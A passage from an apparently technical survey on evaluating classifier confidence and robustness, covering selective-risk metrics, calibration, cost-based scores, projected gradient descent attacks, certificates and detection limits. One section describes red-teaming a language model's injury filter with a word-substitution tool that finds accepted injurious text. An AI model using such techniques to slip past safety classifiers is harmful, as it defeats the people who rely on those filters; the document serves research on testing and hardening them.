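Software can distort the curve by mishandling tied confidences. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes a program that treated tied predictions as separate steps, so the curve depended on their arbitrary order. Another program let the risk drop to zero beyond the strictest threshold, which favored classifiers with many predictions tied at the highest confidence. Both flaws matter for networks that often output a confidence of exactly 1.

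AURC also gives great weight to confident errors. In the table, the error at 0.95 raises the selective risk in eight rows and accounts for 0.143 of the total of 0.187. The error at 0.55 accounts for 0.010. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show that this can reverse a comparison. Ten predictions are enough to reproduce the problem:

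| | Classifier P | Classifier Q |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the errors, from most to least confident | 1, 10 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Chance that a right answer outranks a wrong one | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| AURC | 0.303 | 0.259 |
| AUGRC | 0.110 | 0.180 |

Q is less accurate than P and worse at sorting its answers, but it has the better AURC. Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of confident errors by the number of all inputs, including those on which the classifier abstains. The area under the resulting curve is the AUGRC, shown in the last row, and P has the better value. When they ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets.

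The extra weight AURC puts on the top of the ranking is justified for applications that answer only at very high confidence, but it also makes AURC sensitive to bad labels. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, Traub and colleagues traced the first peaks of a risk curve to four of the classifier's 446 errors. The most confident errors there were on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images.

### Calibration and ranking

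Classifiers A, B and C from the previous section all have an accuracy and an average confidence of 0.90. A reports 0.90 on everything, C reports 0.99 on the easy half of the inputs and 0.81 on the hard half, and B does the reverse. Suppose a fourth classifier, D, makes the same predictions as C but reports 0.60 where C reports 0.99, and 0.55 where C reports 0.81. If ties are broken at random, the results are:

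| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.325 |
| AURC | 0.100 | 0.162 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

A is calibrated, but its confidences do not separate its right answers from its wrong ones, so abstaining on some inputs does not lower the error rate on the rest. D's confidences are far too low, but they sort the inputs exactly as C's do. A user who sets D's threshold at 0.58 gets the same answers, with the same 1% error rate, as a user who sets C's at 0.90.

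Calibration does limit how bad the ranking can be. If confidence matches accuracy at every level, the error rate among the answers is one minus their average confidence, so raising the threshold cannot increase it. A's flat curve is therefore the worst possible for a calibrated classifier with 90% accuracy. B's curve is worse than flat, which is only possible because B is miscalibrated.

Recalibration usually does little to improve the ranking of predictions by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out that any adjustment that preserves the order of the confidences leaves the selected inputs unchanged at every coverage. Histogram binning can make the ranking worse, because it gives every prediction in a bin the same confidence.

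Temperature scaling can change how predictions rank by confidence when there are more than two labels, because confidence depends on all the scores. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 78.7%, and scores of 1.5, 0 and −10 give 81.8%. With $T = 0.5$, these become 96.5% and 95.3%, so the order flips. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but left the ranking almost as far from perfect as before. Ensembles of five networks improved the ranking most, because averaging the networks reorders the predictions. Some of the remaining gap is aleatoric, so no confidence score can remove it.

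A medical study shows how easily evaluators can confuse calibration with ranking. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. One model, MedFuse, had a calibration error of only about 2 percentage points. The chance that it scored a patient with a condition above one without it was 0.739 over all patients, but averaged 0.705 as the model abstained on a growing share of uncertain cases. Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the drop to severe miscalibration on patients who had the condition, for whom they measured an average error of 49 points.

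That figure is hard to interpret because the calculation appears to group patients by their true diagnosis. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and a model gives every patient a 10% probability of having it. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its probability is 90 percentage points too low for the patients who have the condition. A large error of this kind may therefore mean only that the model is poor at separating ill patients from healthy ones. The drop from 0.739 to 0.705 also doesn't show that the remaining answers contained more mistakes. For a rare condition, the most uncertain patients are often those with the highest predicted risk, and removing them leaves a group that is harder to rank but contains fewer errors.

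### A different best score for each task

Besides abstention, researchers use uncertainty to detect inputs from an unfamiliar source (out-of-distribution detection) and to choose which inputs people should label next (active learning). They often treat success at these tasks as evidence that a method estimates epistemic uncertainty well. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) argue that no single score can serve all of these purposes, and propose regret as a direct target for epistemic uncertainty.

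Regret is the part of a classifier's expected loss that a better classifier could avoid. For an input $x$, let $T(x)$ be the expected loss of the classifier's prediction under the true label probabilities, and $A(x)$ the expected loss of the best possible prediction. Then

$$E(x) = T(x) - A(x)$$

Suppose 35 of 50 people label a photograph "cat" and 15 label it "dog", and we treat this split as the truth. A classifier that predicts "cat" has a 30% chance of error. No classifier can do better, so its regret is zero. A classifier that predicts "dog" has a 70% chance of error, so its regret is 40 percentage points. Someone who wants few errors might abstain even when the prediction is "cat", but someone who wants to know where a better model would help should not abstain in that case.

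For an exact Bayesian model, the mutual information used to measure disagreement in an ensemble equals the regret under log loss, averaged over the posterior. Researchers who know the true label probabilities can therefore check estimates of mutual information against regret.

Paplhám and colleagues set out the ideal score for each task:

| Task | Best score for an input |
|---|---|
| Abstaining to reduce errors | Expected loss of the current prediction, $T(x)$ |
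| Abstaining to reduce regret | Avoidable part of that loss, $E(x)$ |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | How much more common the input is in the unfamiliar source than in the familiar one |
| Choosing one input to label | Expected reduction in loss over all inputs after retraining with its label |

The score for detecting unfamiliar inputs does not depend on whether the classifier is right. A photograph from a new camera is unfamiliar even if every classifier recognises the cat in it. The score for active learning depends on how much a label would improve the classifier's predictions on other inputs, so labelling a very unusual image may be nearly useless even if its regret is high.

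A user may also want to limit both the error rate and the regret. Paplhám and colleagues proved that the best score is then $(1-\lambda)A(x) + \lambda E(x)$, with $\lambda$ between ½ and 1. This score ranks inputs by total expected loss when $\lambda$ is ½ and by regret alone when $\lambda$ is 1. The theorem assumes that the true values of $A$ and $E$ are available and that these scores vary continuously over the inputs.

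To see whether the differences matter in practice, they ranked 14 uncertainty methods on datasets with repeated human labels, including CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The ranking by regret had a correlation of 0.18 with the ranking by out-of-distribution detection for similar-looking unfamiliar images, and 0.04 for very different ones. Its correlation with the ranking by active learning was also 0.18. Random variation in training does not explain these low correlations, since the regret rankings from two training runs had a correlation of 0.93.

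On CIFAR-10H, ranking by abstention agreed much better with ranking by regret, with a correlation of 0.96, because most of the errors were avoidable. The correlation fell to 0.25 on a dataset of tree photographs, where networks trained on the full spread of human labels made mostly unavoidable errors. Even the true regret was a poor guide to which images to label. Selecting images by standard scores, such as the entropy of the prediction, generally worked better, and on several datasets so did selecting them at random.

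Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, found a similar pattern. A single network was hard to beat at abstention on ImageNet, but ensembles clearly beat it at detecting very different images. In active learning on tabular data, total uncertainty worked better than epistemic uncertainty, although epistemic uncertainty is supposed to show where more data would help. The two studies share software and two authors, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

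Measuring regret requires repeated labels, which few datasets have, and treats the annotators' split as the truth. It also doesn't distinguish a shortage of data from a network that is too simple or badly trained, since both cause avoidable loss. Paplhám and colleagues used one architecture per dataset, so their rankings could change with a different one.

### Metrics built from costs

If the right score depends on the decision, we can use the decision to define the metric. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) call a metric decision-aligned if it ranks classifiers in the same order as their average usefulness over a range of decisions. In one of their examples, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. Let $c$ be the harm of an unnecessary treatment divided by the combined harm of an unnecessary treatment and a missed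 disease. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds $c$. If a missed disease is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary treatment, $c$ is 0.1.

Common metrics correspond to different assumptions about $c$. Accuracy corresponds to $c = 0.5$. A model that gives every ill patient a 20% probability of disease and every healthy patient 2% leads to perfect decisions at $c = 0.1$, but accuracy counts it as wrong about every ill patient. The Brier score weights all values of $c$ equally, and log loss gives the most weight to values near 0 and 1. Calibration error doesn't correspond to any weighting, because the consequences of a treatment decision depend only on that patient, while the effect of one prediction on calibration error depends on the others in its bin.

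Schneider and colleagues propose choosing a plausible weighting of the costs and averaging the resulting losses. They tested this on a wind farm that sells electricity a day ahead and pays penalties when its forecast is wrong. They measured how well each metric's ranking of models agreed with the ranking by profit, on a scale from −1 to 1. The median agreement was 0.16 for the new metrics and −0.16 for log loss. Agreement for the new metrics was still weak, and it ranged from about −0.1 to 0.4 across test samples.

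Estienne and colleagues apply the same idea to abstention. Their metric, ECUAS, assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and $\gamma$ to an abstention. They assume that the user answers whenever $1-c \le \gamma$, where $c$ is the classifier's confidence. Because $\gamma$ varies between users, they average the penalty over the possible values of $\gamma$, with weights proportional to $\gamma^{n-1}$. The parameter $n$ controls how heavily ECUAS penalizes confident errors.

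With very many labels and $n = 1$, all values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 have equal weight, which Estienne and colleagues scale to 2. Users with $\gamma$ below $1-c$ abstain, and their costs add up to $(1-c)^2$. The others accept the answer, which costs them nothing if it is right and adds $2c$ if it is wrong. The total is therefore

$$\begin{cases}(1-c)^2 & \text{if the prediction is right}\\ (1-c)^2 + 2c = 1 + c^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

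Averaged over all predictions, ECUAS is the error rate plus the Brier score on the predicted label. It is 0.182 for classifier C, 0.190 for A and 0.292 for D. D ties with C on AURC, well ahead of A, but comes last on ECUAS because a user who takes D's low confidences literally will abstain far too often.

At $n = 0$, the cost of a wrong answer is $(1-c) - \ln(1-c)$, which grows without limit as confidence approaches 1. Estienne and colleagues recommend this setting when accepting a wrong answer would be disastrous. They tested it on two CIFAR-100 networks, scaling the results so that a classifier that ignores its input scores 1:

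| | Calibration error | AURC | ECUAS, $n=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 0.103 | 0.112 | 0.605 |
| VGG19 | 0.197 | 0.082 | 0.970 |
| VGG19, recalibrated | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.501 |

VGG19 is the better network by AURC even before recalibration, but until it is recalibrated, its ECUAS is hardly better than that of a classifier that ignores the photographs. Which result matters depends on how people will use the network. Estienne and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics may not suit users who tune the threshold on their own data and don't need to interpret the confidence as a probability.

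The two proposals also differ on extreme costs. Setting $n = 0$ gives most weight to users for whom abstaining costs almost nothing. Schneider and colleagues call both such weightings and the Brier score's equal weights "pathological".

But equal weights are reasonable for someone who publishes a classifier without knowing who will use it. Traub and colleagues defend general-purpose scores on similar grounds. The risk at 70% coverage is useful to a hospital that has chosen that coverage, but researchers developing a new method need to compare it with others over all thresholds. Schneider and colleagues accept that no single metric covers every use and that a chosen weighting can be wrong, and they recommend reporting several. A general score such as the Brier score is also harder to manipulate than a metric whose weights the classifier's developer has picked.

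### Errors too rare to sample

All these metrics are averages over a test set, and a test set may contain no example of a rare confident error. If such errors occur independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean run satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

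After 10,000 trials without a confident error, a confident error rate of 3 in 10,000 is still possible at 95% confidence. At that rate, a classifier that sorts a million letters a day for a post office could confidently misdirect 300 of them. Supporting a claim of fewer than one in a million would take about three million trials without a confident error, and a single such error would raise the upper limit to about 4.7 in three million.

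Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no trial participant had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that seeing no cases does not show that a drug is safe. The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that using it to assign frequencies can make some side effects look more common than they are.

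The calculation also requires independent trials, so ten crops of one photograph do not count as ten trials. The threshold must be fixed before the test, because anyone can get a result without errors by setting it just above the highest confidence among the wrong answers. In the table of ten predictions, a threshold of 0.96 leaves two answers, both right. Even with that threshold fixed in advance, two trials without errors would be compatible with an error rate of up to 78%.

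A larger sample lowers the limit only for inputs from the same source, not for inputs someone has chosen to cause an error. In the two-spheres experiment, the best-fitting model erred so rarely that a test on 10,000 held-out points would have had at least a 90% chance of finding no errors, but a deliberate search still found confident errors.

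## Adversarial error

Adversarial error measures what a deliberate search can find. Each test input $x$ has an allowed set $S(x)$, such as all versions of a photograph in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount. The adversary picks the worst member of that set, and the metric is the share of test inputs for which the classifier $f$ then gives the wrong label:

$$E_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\hat x \in S(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[f(\hat x) \neq y_i]$$

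The allowed set includes the original input, so adversarial error can't be lower than the ordinary error rate. Many papers report robust accuracy instead, which is one minus the adversarial error.

For a classifier that can abstain, a second version counts only errors with confidence $c$ at or above the threshold $\tau$:

$$E_{\text{conf}}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\hat x \in S(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[f(\hat x) \neq y_i \text{ and } c(\hat x) \ge \tau]$$

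If an adversary smudges an address until the sorting machine passes the letter to a clerk, this number does not increase. Attacks that change the confidence but not the predicted label don't affect the first version either.

A classifier that always abstains has zero error under the second version. To prevent this, *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) also counts an error whenever the classifier abstains on the unaltered input or misclassifies it.

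### Allowed sets

Researchers usually limit the adversary to small changes, which lets them assume that the true label stays the same without checking the altered images. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at 32 × 32 pixels. The most common limit, $\ell_\infty \le 8/255$, lets each number change by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Another common limit, $\ell_2 \le 0.5$, restricts the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images when the scale runs from 0 to 1.

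Neither set contains the other. Moving all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$, which exceeds the $\ell_2$ limit. But within the $\ell_2$ limit, the adversary can change a single number by half its range, which is more than 8/255. A classifier can therefore do well on one set and badly on the other, so *Auto-ART* (2026), a system for automated robustness tests, measures distance in three ways.

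Adversarial error can vary greatly with the choice of set. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 92.78% on images with common corruptions and about 74% against an adversary with the 8/255 limit. The corruptions can be much more visible than the adversary's changes, but they aren't chosen to fool a particular network.

Allowing only small changes also excludes nearly everything an attacker could do in practice, such as taking a new photograph. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) considers a limit of 16 steps around every image in the ImageNet test set. Together, the images within these limits make up a vanishingly small fraction of all possible images.

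### Projected gradient descent

The error indicator in the formula is always 0 or 1, and most small changes to an image leave it as it was, so it gives a search no direction. Adversaries therefore maximise the classifier's loss, usually log loss, which rises smoothly as the probability of the true label falls. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start at the original input or at a random point in the allowed set.
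2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each number.
3. Move every number by a fixed step $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any number that has gone past its limit to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and record a failure if the classifier mislabels the result.

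For an $\ell_\infty$ limit, one round is

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{S(x)}\!\left(x^{(t)} + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\right)$$

where $\Pi_{S(x)}$ is the projection. (The method climbs the loss, but minimising the negative loss is the same thing, hence "descent".)

Take a linear classifier for images of three pixels. Its score is $s = 4x_1 - 3x_2 + 2x_3 - 1$, and the probability of "cat" is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A picture of a cat has the pixels 0.60, 0.40 and 0.50, which gives a score of 1.20 and a probability of 76.9%. The gradient of the log loss is minus the probability of "dog", 0.231, times the weights:

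$$-0.231 \times (4, -3, 2) = (-0.93,\ 0.69,\ -0.46)$$

The adversary should therefore darken the first and third pixels and brighten the second. Suppose the step size is 0.10 and no pixel may change by more than 0.15 in total.

| | Pixels | Score | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60, 0.40, 0.50 | 1.20 | 76.9% |
| After one step | 0.50, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.30 | 57.4% |
| After two steps, before projection | 0.40, 0.60, 0.30 | −0.60 | 35.4% |
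| After two steps and projection | 0.45, 0.55, 0.35 | −0.15 | 46.3% |

The classifier now predicts "dog" with a confidence of 53.7%. This counts towards adversarial error, but not as a confident error if the classifier abstains below 80% confidence. The lowest score within a limit $\epsilon$ is $1.20 - 9\epsilon$, because the absolute values of the weights add up to 9. An error is possible once $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.133, while a confident error requires an $\epsilon$ of at least 0.287.

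The same sum explains why tiny changes to large images are effective. If a linear classifier gives each of 3,072 numbers a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, changing every number by 8/255 can shift its score by 9.6, enough to turn 99% confidence in the right label into more than 99% confidence in the wrong one.

Researchers typically run many small steps. *Auto-ART* uses 100 steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses 20 or 100 steps, each a tenth of the limit. Even 20 steps of that size could move a pixel twice as far as the limit allows, so the search has room to change direction. The adversary attacks an ensemble by following the gradient of the averaged prediction. Classifiers that behave randomly need more care, because a single gradient may be misleading.

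With more than two labels, an adversary that maximises the log loss can miss confident errors. Suppose the classifier gives the true label 1% and each of nine other labels 11% on one altered image. On another, it gives the true label 15% and one wrong label 85%. The log loss is 4.6 for the first image and 1.9 for the second, but only the second is a confident error at a threshold of 0.80. To find confident errors, the adversary should maximise the highest probability of any wrong label, as Bekasov and Murray did on the two spheres.

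### Lower bounds and certificates

PGD always finds the worst point for a linear classifier, because the signs of the gradient are the same everywhere. The loss of a deep network has many local peaks, and the search may stop at one where the predicted label is still correct. Every failure PGD finds is real, but it may miss others, so the measured adversarial error is a lower bound on the true one, and the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound.

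The gap can be enormous. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) tested face classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard package of four searches. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. A third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the last, Square, makes random changes without using gradients. One network, trained with a privacy defence called MID, had these results on 1,024 images with a limit of about 8/255:

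| Search | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Square | 88.8% |
| FAB | 16.9% |
| Either version of PGD | 0.9% |
| Best of all four for each image | 0% |

An evaluator who had used only Square would have reported an adversarial error of 11.2%, when the true figure is 100%.

Some defences make errors harder to find without removing them. Brown and colleagues deliberately built one that adds random noise to the image and then rounds the output probabilities to 0 or 1. The rounding leaves no gradient for an attack to follow, and the noise keeps moving the boundary between the labels, which disrupts searches that move along it. The defence stopped both of the small-change attacks they had prepared, although the underlying network was no better.

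The RobustBench leaderboard has also had to correct for weak searches. A CIFAR-10 network called MeanSparse has a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first. An attack adapted to its extra operation lowered this to 73.10%, just below the current leader's 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, a MeanSparse network likewise fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, and now ranks behind one with 42.66%. RobustBench's maintainers ask for such adapted attacks and regard them as complementary to AutoAttack.

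A stronger or different search can reveal failures that the first one missed. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that on its CIFAR-10 networks, the full AutoAttack package found no failures beyond those found by the two versions of PGD. This makes a hidden weakness less likely, but all four searches could still miss the same weakness.

A certificate errs in the opposite direction. It is a proof that a classifier labels every point in an allowed set correctly. For the three-pixel classifier, the formula $1.20 - 9\epsilon$ is such a proof for any limit below 0.133. For a deep network, one simple method tracks the range of values each unit could take, but the ranges are often too wide because the method treats related units as independent. Suppose a pixel $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, one unit outputs $5x$, another outputs $4x$, and the score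 is the difference. The score equals $x$, so it is always positive. But the units' ranges are 2.0 to 3.0 and 1.6 to 2.4, so the method can prove only that the score is between −0.4 and 1.4, and it can't certify the input even though no error exists.

The share of inputs without a certificate is an upper bound on adversarial error. Checking every allowed version of each image would give the exact error, but with a limit of 4/255 a CIFAR-10 photograph has about $9^{3072}$ allowed versions, a number with more than 2,900 digits. In 2021, Tramèr gave 39% as the best certified accuracy at that limit, while networks tested only by attack reached about 79%. These figures come from different networks, so they do not bound the same adversarial error.

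### Robust accuracy in 2026

In April 2026, the leading network on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 classified 93.68% of the ordinary test images correctly, and 73.71% under attack with the 8/255 limit. Its adversarial error was at least 26.29%, including the 6.32% of images it got wrong without an attack. Its training data included 300 million synthetic images as well as the original photographs.

Most networks on the leaderboard do much worse. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, averaged the results of 186 of them, all published by 2024, and compared their accuracy on ordinary images with that of similar networks without adversarial training. In adversarial training, a network learns from images that an attack alters during training.

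| Dataset and limit | Networks | Mean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.5 points |

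The last column is approximate because Bunzel found an exact counterpart for only about half of the networks. If only those networks are counted, the loss on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points instead of 17.5. The robust accuracies come from AutoAttack without later corrections, and Bunzel still names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 network, at 75.28%.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in which attackers could use any image, as long as people agreed on what it showed. Defenders would submit classifiers that answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would receive the code and the trained weights, and would win by submitting a single picture of a bird that the classifier labelled a bicycle, or the reverse. Half of the prize money would go to the first defence to survive for 90 days.

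If changes to an image are unlimited, its label may change too, so at least three people would judge each submission. An image would count only if all of them were sure that it showed one of the two objects and not the other. The object also had to be real, completely visible and at least half the size of the image. These rules excluded, for example, random noise and a bird riding a bicycle. Brown and Olsson (2018) explained in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* that they wanted to make the task as easy as possible for defenders.

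The organisers required 80% coverage on a private set of clean images to rule out classifiers that always abstain. The proposal states this rule in several ways, and the strictest version requires perfect accuracy on 80% of the set. A defence could abstain on any number of the attackers' images.

The contest was to begin once someone had solved a warm-up with fixed attacks. These were 1,000 images with small changes to many pixels, 1,000 rotated and shifted images, and 100 from a search along the boundary between the labels. A copy of the project's page at Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* gives the scores, measured as accuracy at 80% coverage:

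| Classifier | Clean | Rotated and shifted | Small changes | Boundary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The undefended network's score shows that abstention alone helps little. The network could abstain on a fifth of the images, but it classified hardly any of the rest correctly after small changes were made to them.

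In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were verifying the LLR result and preparing to launch the full contest. The full contest seems never to have opened, and there is no sign that anyone won the main prize. The contest's code last changed in September 2020, according to a December 2025 entry at Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*. LLR's perfect score therefore shows only that it resisted 2,100 images prepared in advance. Attackers with access to its weights and a free choice of photographs would have been a much harder test.

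### Attacker effort

When attackers can submit anything and keep trying until they succeed, the error rate on their submissions is always 100%. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) instead measured how long an attack took. The team, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted a language model to write story continuations in which no character was injured. The model generated a sentence, and a classifier rejected it if the estimated probability of an injury was above about 0.2%.

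At this very strict threshold, the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but raters liked the filtered stories almost exactly as much as the unfiltered ones. The threshold also made errors on ordinary text too rare to compare classifiers. Each of four classifiers missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious examples in the test set.

Ziegler and colleagues hired contractors to write passages that described an injury but that the classifier would accept, then trained new classifiers on the results. Their attack tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's output. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, sorted by how much they lowered the estimated probability of injury. The contractors thus followed the gradient much as PGD does, while checking that the text still described an injury. The table gives the average time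 per successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Training doubled the time contractors took with the tool and slightly more than doubled the time they took without it. An error rate could not have shown this improvement, because the contractors still succeeded against every classifier.

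But the times depend on who is attacking and what they count as a success. The contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the better classifiers. In the worst of ten examples against the original classifier, a character has lost a hand, while in the worst of ten against the final one, a character meets a father who is implicitly dead. If the contractors had needed equally clear injuries each time, training might have more than doubled the time. However, the researchers used the tool differently and found injuries that were more direct and that the classifiers still accepted. The study also trained the classifiers against the same kinds of attack it used to measure them, so the gain may not extend to other kinds.

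In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an interview with Filan, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped for much higher reliability, and training on the contractors' attacks did not measurably reduce errors on ordinary text. Ziegler pointed out that the two measurements relate to different dangers, one being a system that fails very rarely and at random in familiar conditions and the other a system that fails when conditions change noticeably.

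### Does abstention make robustness easier?

The contest allowed defenders to abstain because this seems to make their task much easier. A classifier must still recognise the bird to label an altered picture of it correctly, but it only has to detect that something is wrong to abstain. The MCMC ensemble on the two spheres seems to support this, since its confidence at its worst points was only slightly above 50%.

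In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting altered images and found ways around all of them. Many failed even against attackers who did not know a detector was in use.

Tramèr proved that the advantage of abstaining is limited, at least if one ignores computing time. Suppose a classifier with abstention is robust up to a distance $\epsilon$. That is, it labels the original input correctly, and within that distance it either gives the right label or abstains. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never abstains and is robust up to $\epsilon/2$:

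1. Run the original classifier on the altered input $\hat x$, and if it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it abstains, search within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for an input $x'$ on which it does not abstain, and use the label of $x'$.

The search must succeed, because the unaltered input $x$ lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the original classifier answers on it. The label must also be right. By the triangle inequality,

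$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon,$$

so $x'$ is within the distance at which the original classifier never gives a wrong label.

Suppose a bird is at 0 on a line and a bicycle is at 10. A classifier says "bird" within 1 of the bird, "bicycle" within 1 of the bicycle, and abstains elsewhere. It never confuses the two at distances up to 8. Now an adversary moves the bird to 4, where the classifier abstains. The only label found in a search from 0 to 8 is "bird", so the new classifier gives the right answer. At 5, a search of the same width would find both labels, but 5 is beyond the guaranteed distance of 4.

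The construction resembles error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. It also works in reverse, turning a classifier that is robust up to $\epsilon/2$ into one that abstains and is robust up to $\epsilon$, but accuracy on unaltered inputs may fall to the original's robust accuracy. Abstention can thus double the size of the changes a classifier withstands, but a larger gain would imply that a better classifier without abstention exists.

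The weakness of the argument is the search in step 2. For a deep network, finding a nearby input on which it answers can be intractable, so the theorem doesn't provide a usable classifier. For any system that has to run in a reasonable time, detecting altered inputs could still be much easier than classifying them. Tramèr accepts this possibility but considers it unlikely with current methods. The construction needs no extra training data, and evidence suggests that robustness is limited more by data than by computing power. For example, adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but the failures appear on new images.

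Tramèr therefore uses the theorem to test whether claims about detectors are plausible. One published detector was reported to have a robust accuracy of at least 75% on CIFAR-10 for changes up to an $\ell_2$ distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier well beyond the best available. One detector was supposed to detect changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Such results arose mainly because most of the evaluations used fixed attacks, not ones adapted to the detector.

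Certified results, which a weak search can't inflate, closely fit the factor of two. The best certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the figures were 33% for classifiers and 32% for detectors.

The theorem requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. It therefore doesn't apply to the bird-or-bicycle contest, where an attacker's photograph doesn't have to be close to any test image.

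### How common the failures are, and where they come from

Adversarial error is often 100% for ordinary networks, which makes it useless for comparing them. Two undefended face classifiers in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* classified 95.8% and 95.0% of ordinary images correctly, but none of the attacked ones. Smaller limits on the attack can separate such networks, though their ranking may then depend on the limit. The same study repeated its tests with limits down to 0.00001.

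A high adversarial error also doesn't mean that failures are common within the allowed set. In the three-pixel example, the adversary could cause an error by moving each pixel by up to 0.15. But the classifier is wrong only in a small corner of that set, so if the pixels changed at random within the same limit, it would make a mistake about once in 1,150 tries. A classifier that was wrong on half of the set would have the same adversarial error. This difference matters a great deal if the changes come from a noisy camera, but hardly at all if someone is searching for mistakes.

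Adversarial error also does not show whether a failure is peculiar to one trained model. In the injury study, Ziegler and colleagues had to run the same attacks on several classifiers to find out. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that adversarial training had left old weaknesses in place and not created new ones. Bekasov and Murray had to draw a second ensemble to learn whether a failure was peculiar to the first.

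## Attacks that change the confidence and leave the label alone

Adversarial error counts wrong labels, so it misses attacks that change only the confidence. The three-pixel classifier from the previous section shows the damage such an attack can do. It gives the picture of a cat a score of 1.20 and labels it "cat" with 76.9% confidence. Suppose it also gives a picture of a dog a score of 0.40 and wrongly labels it "cat" with 59.9% confidence. If the classifier abstains when its confidence is below 70%, it labels only the cat picture and makes no mistake.

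Now let an adversary change each pixel by up to 0.12, which can move a score by $9 \times 0.12 = 1.08$. The adversary lowers the score of the cat and raises that of the dog:

| Picture | Prediction | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | "cat" (right) | 76.9% | 53.0% |
| Dog | "cat" (wrong) | 59.9% | 81.5% |

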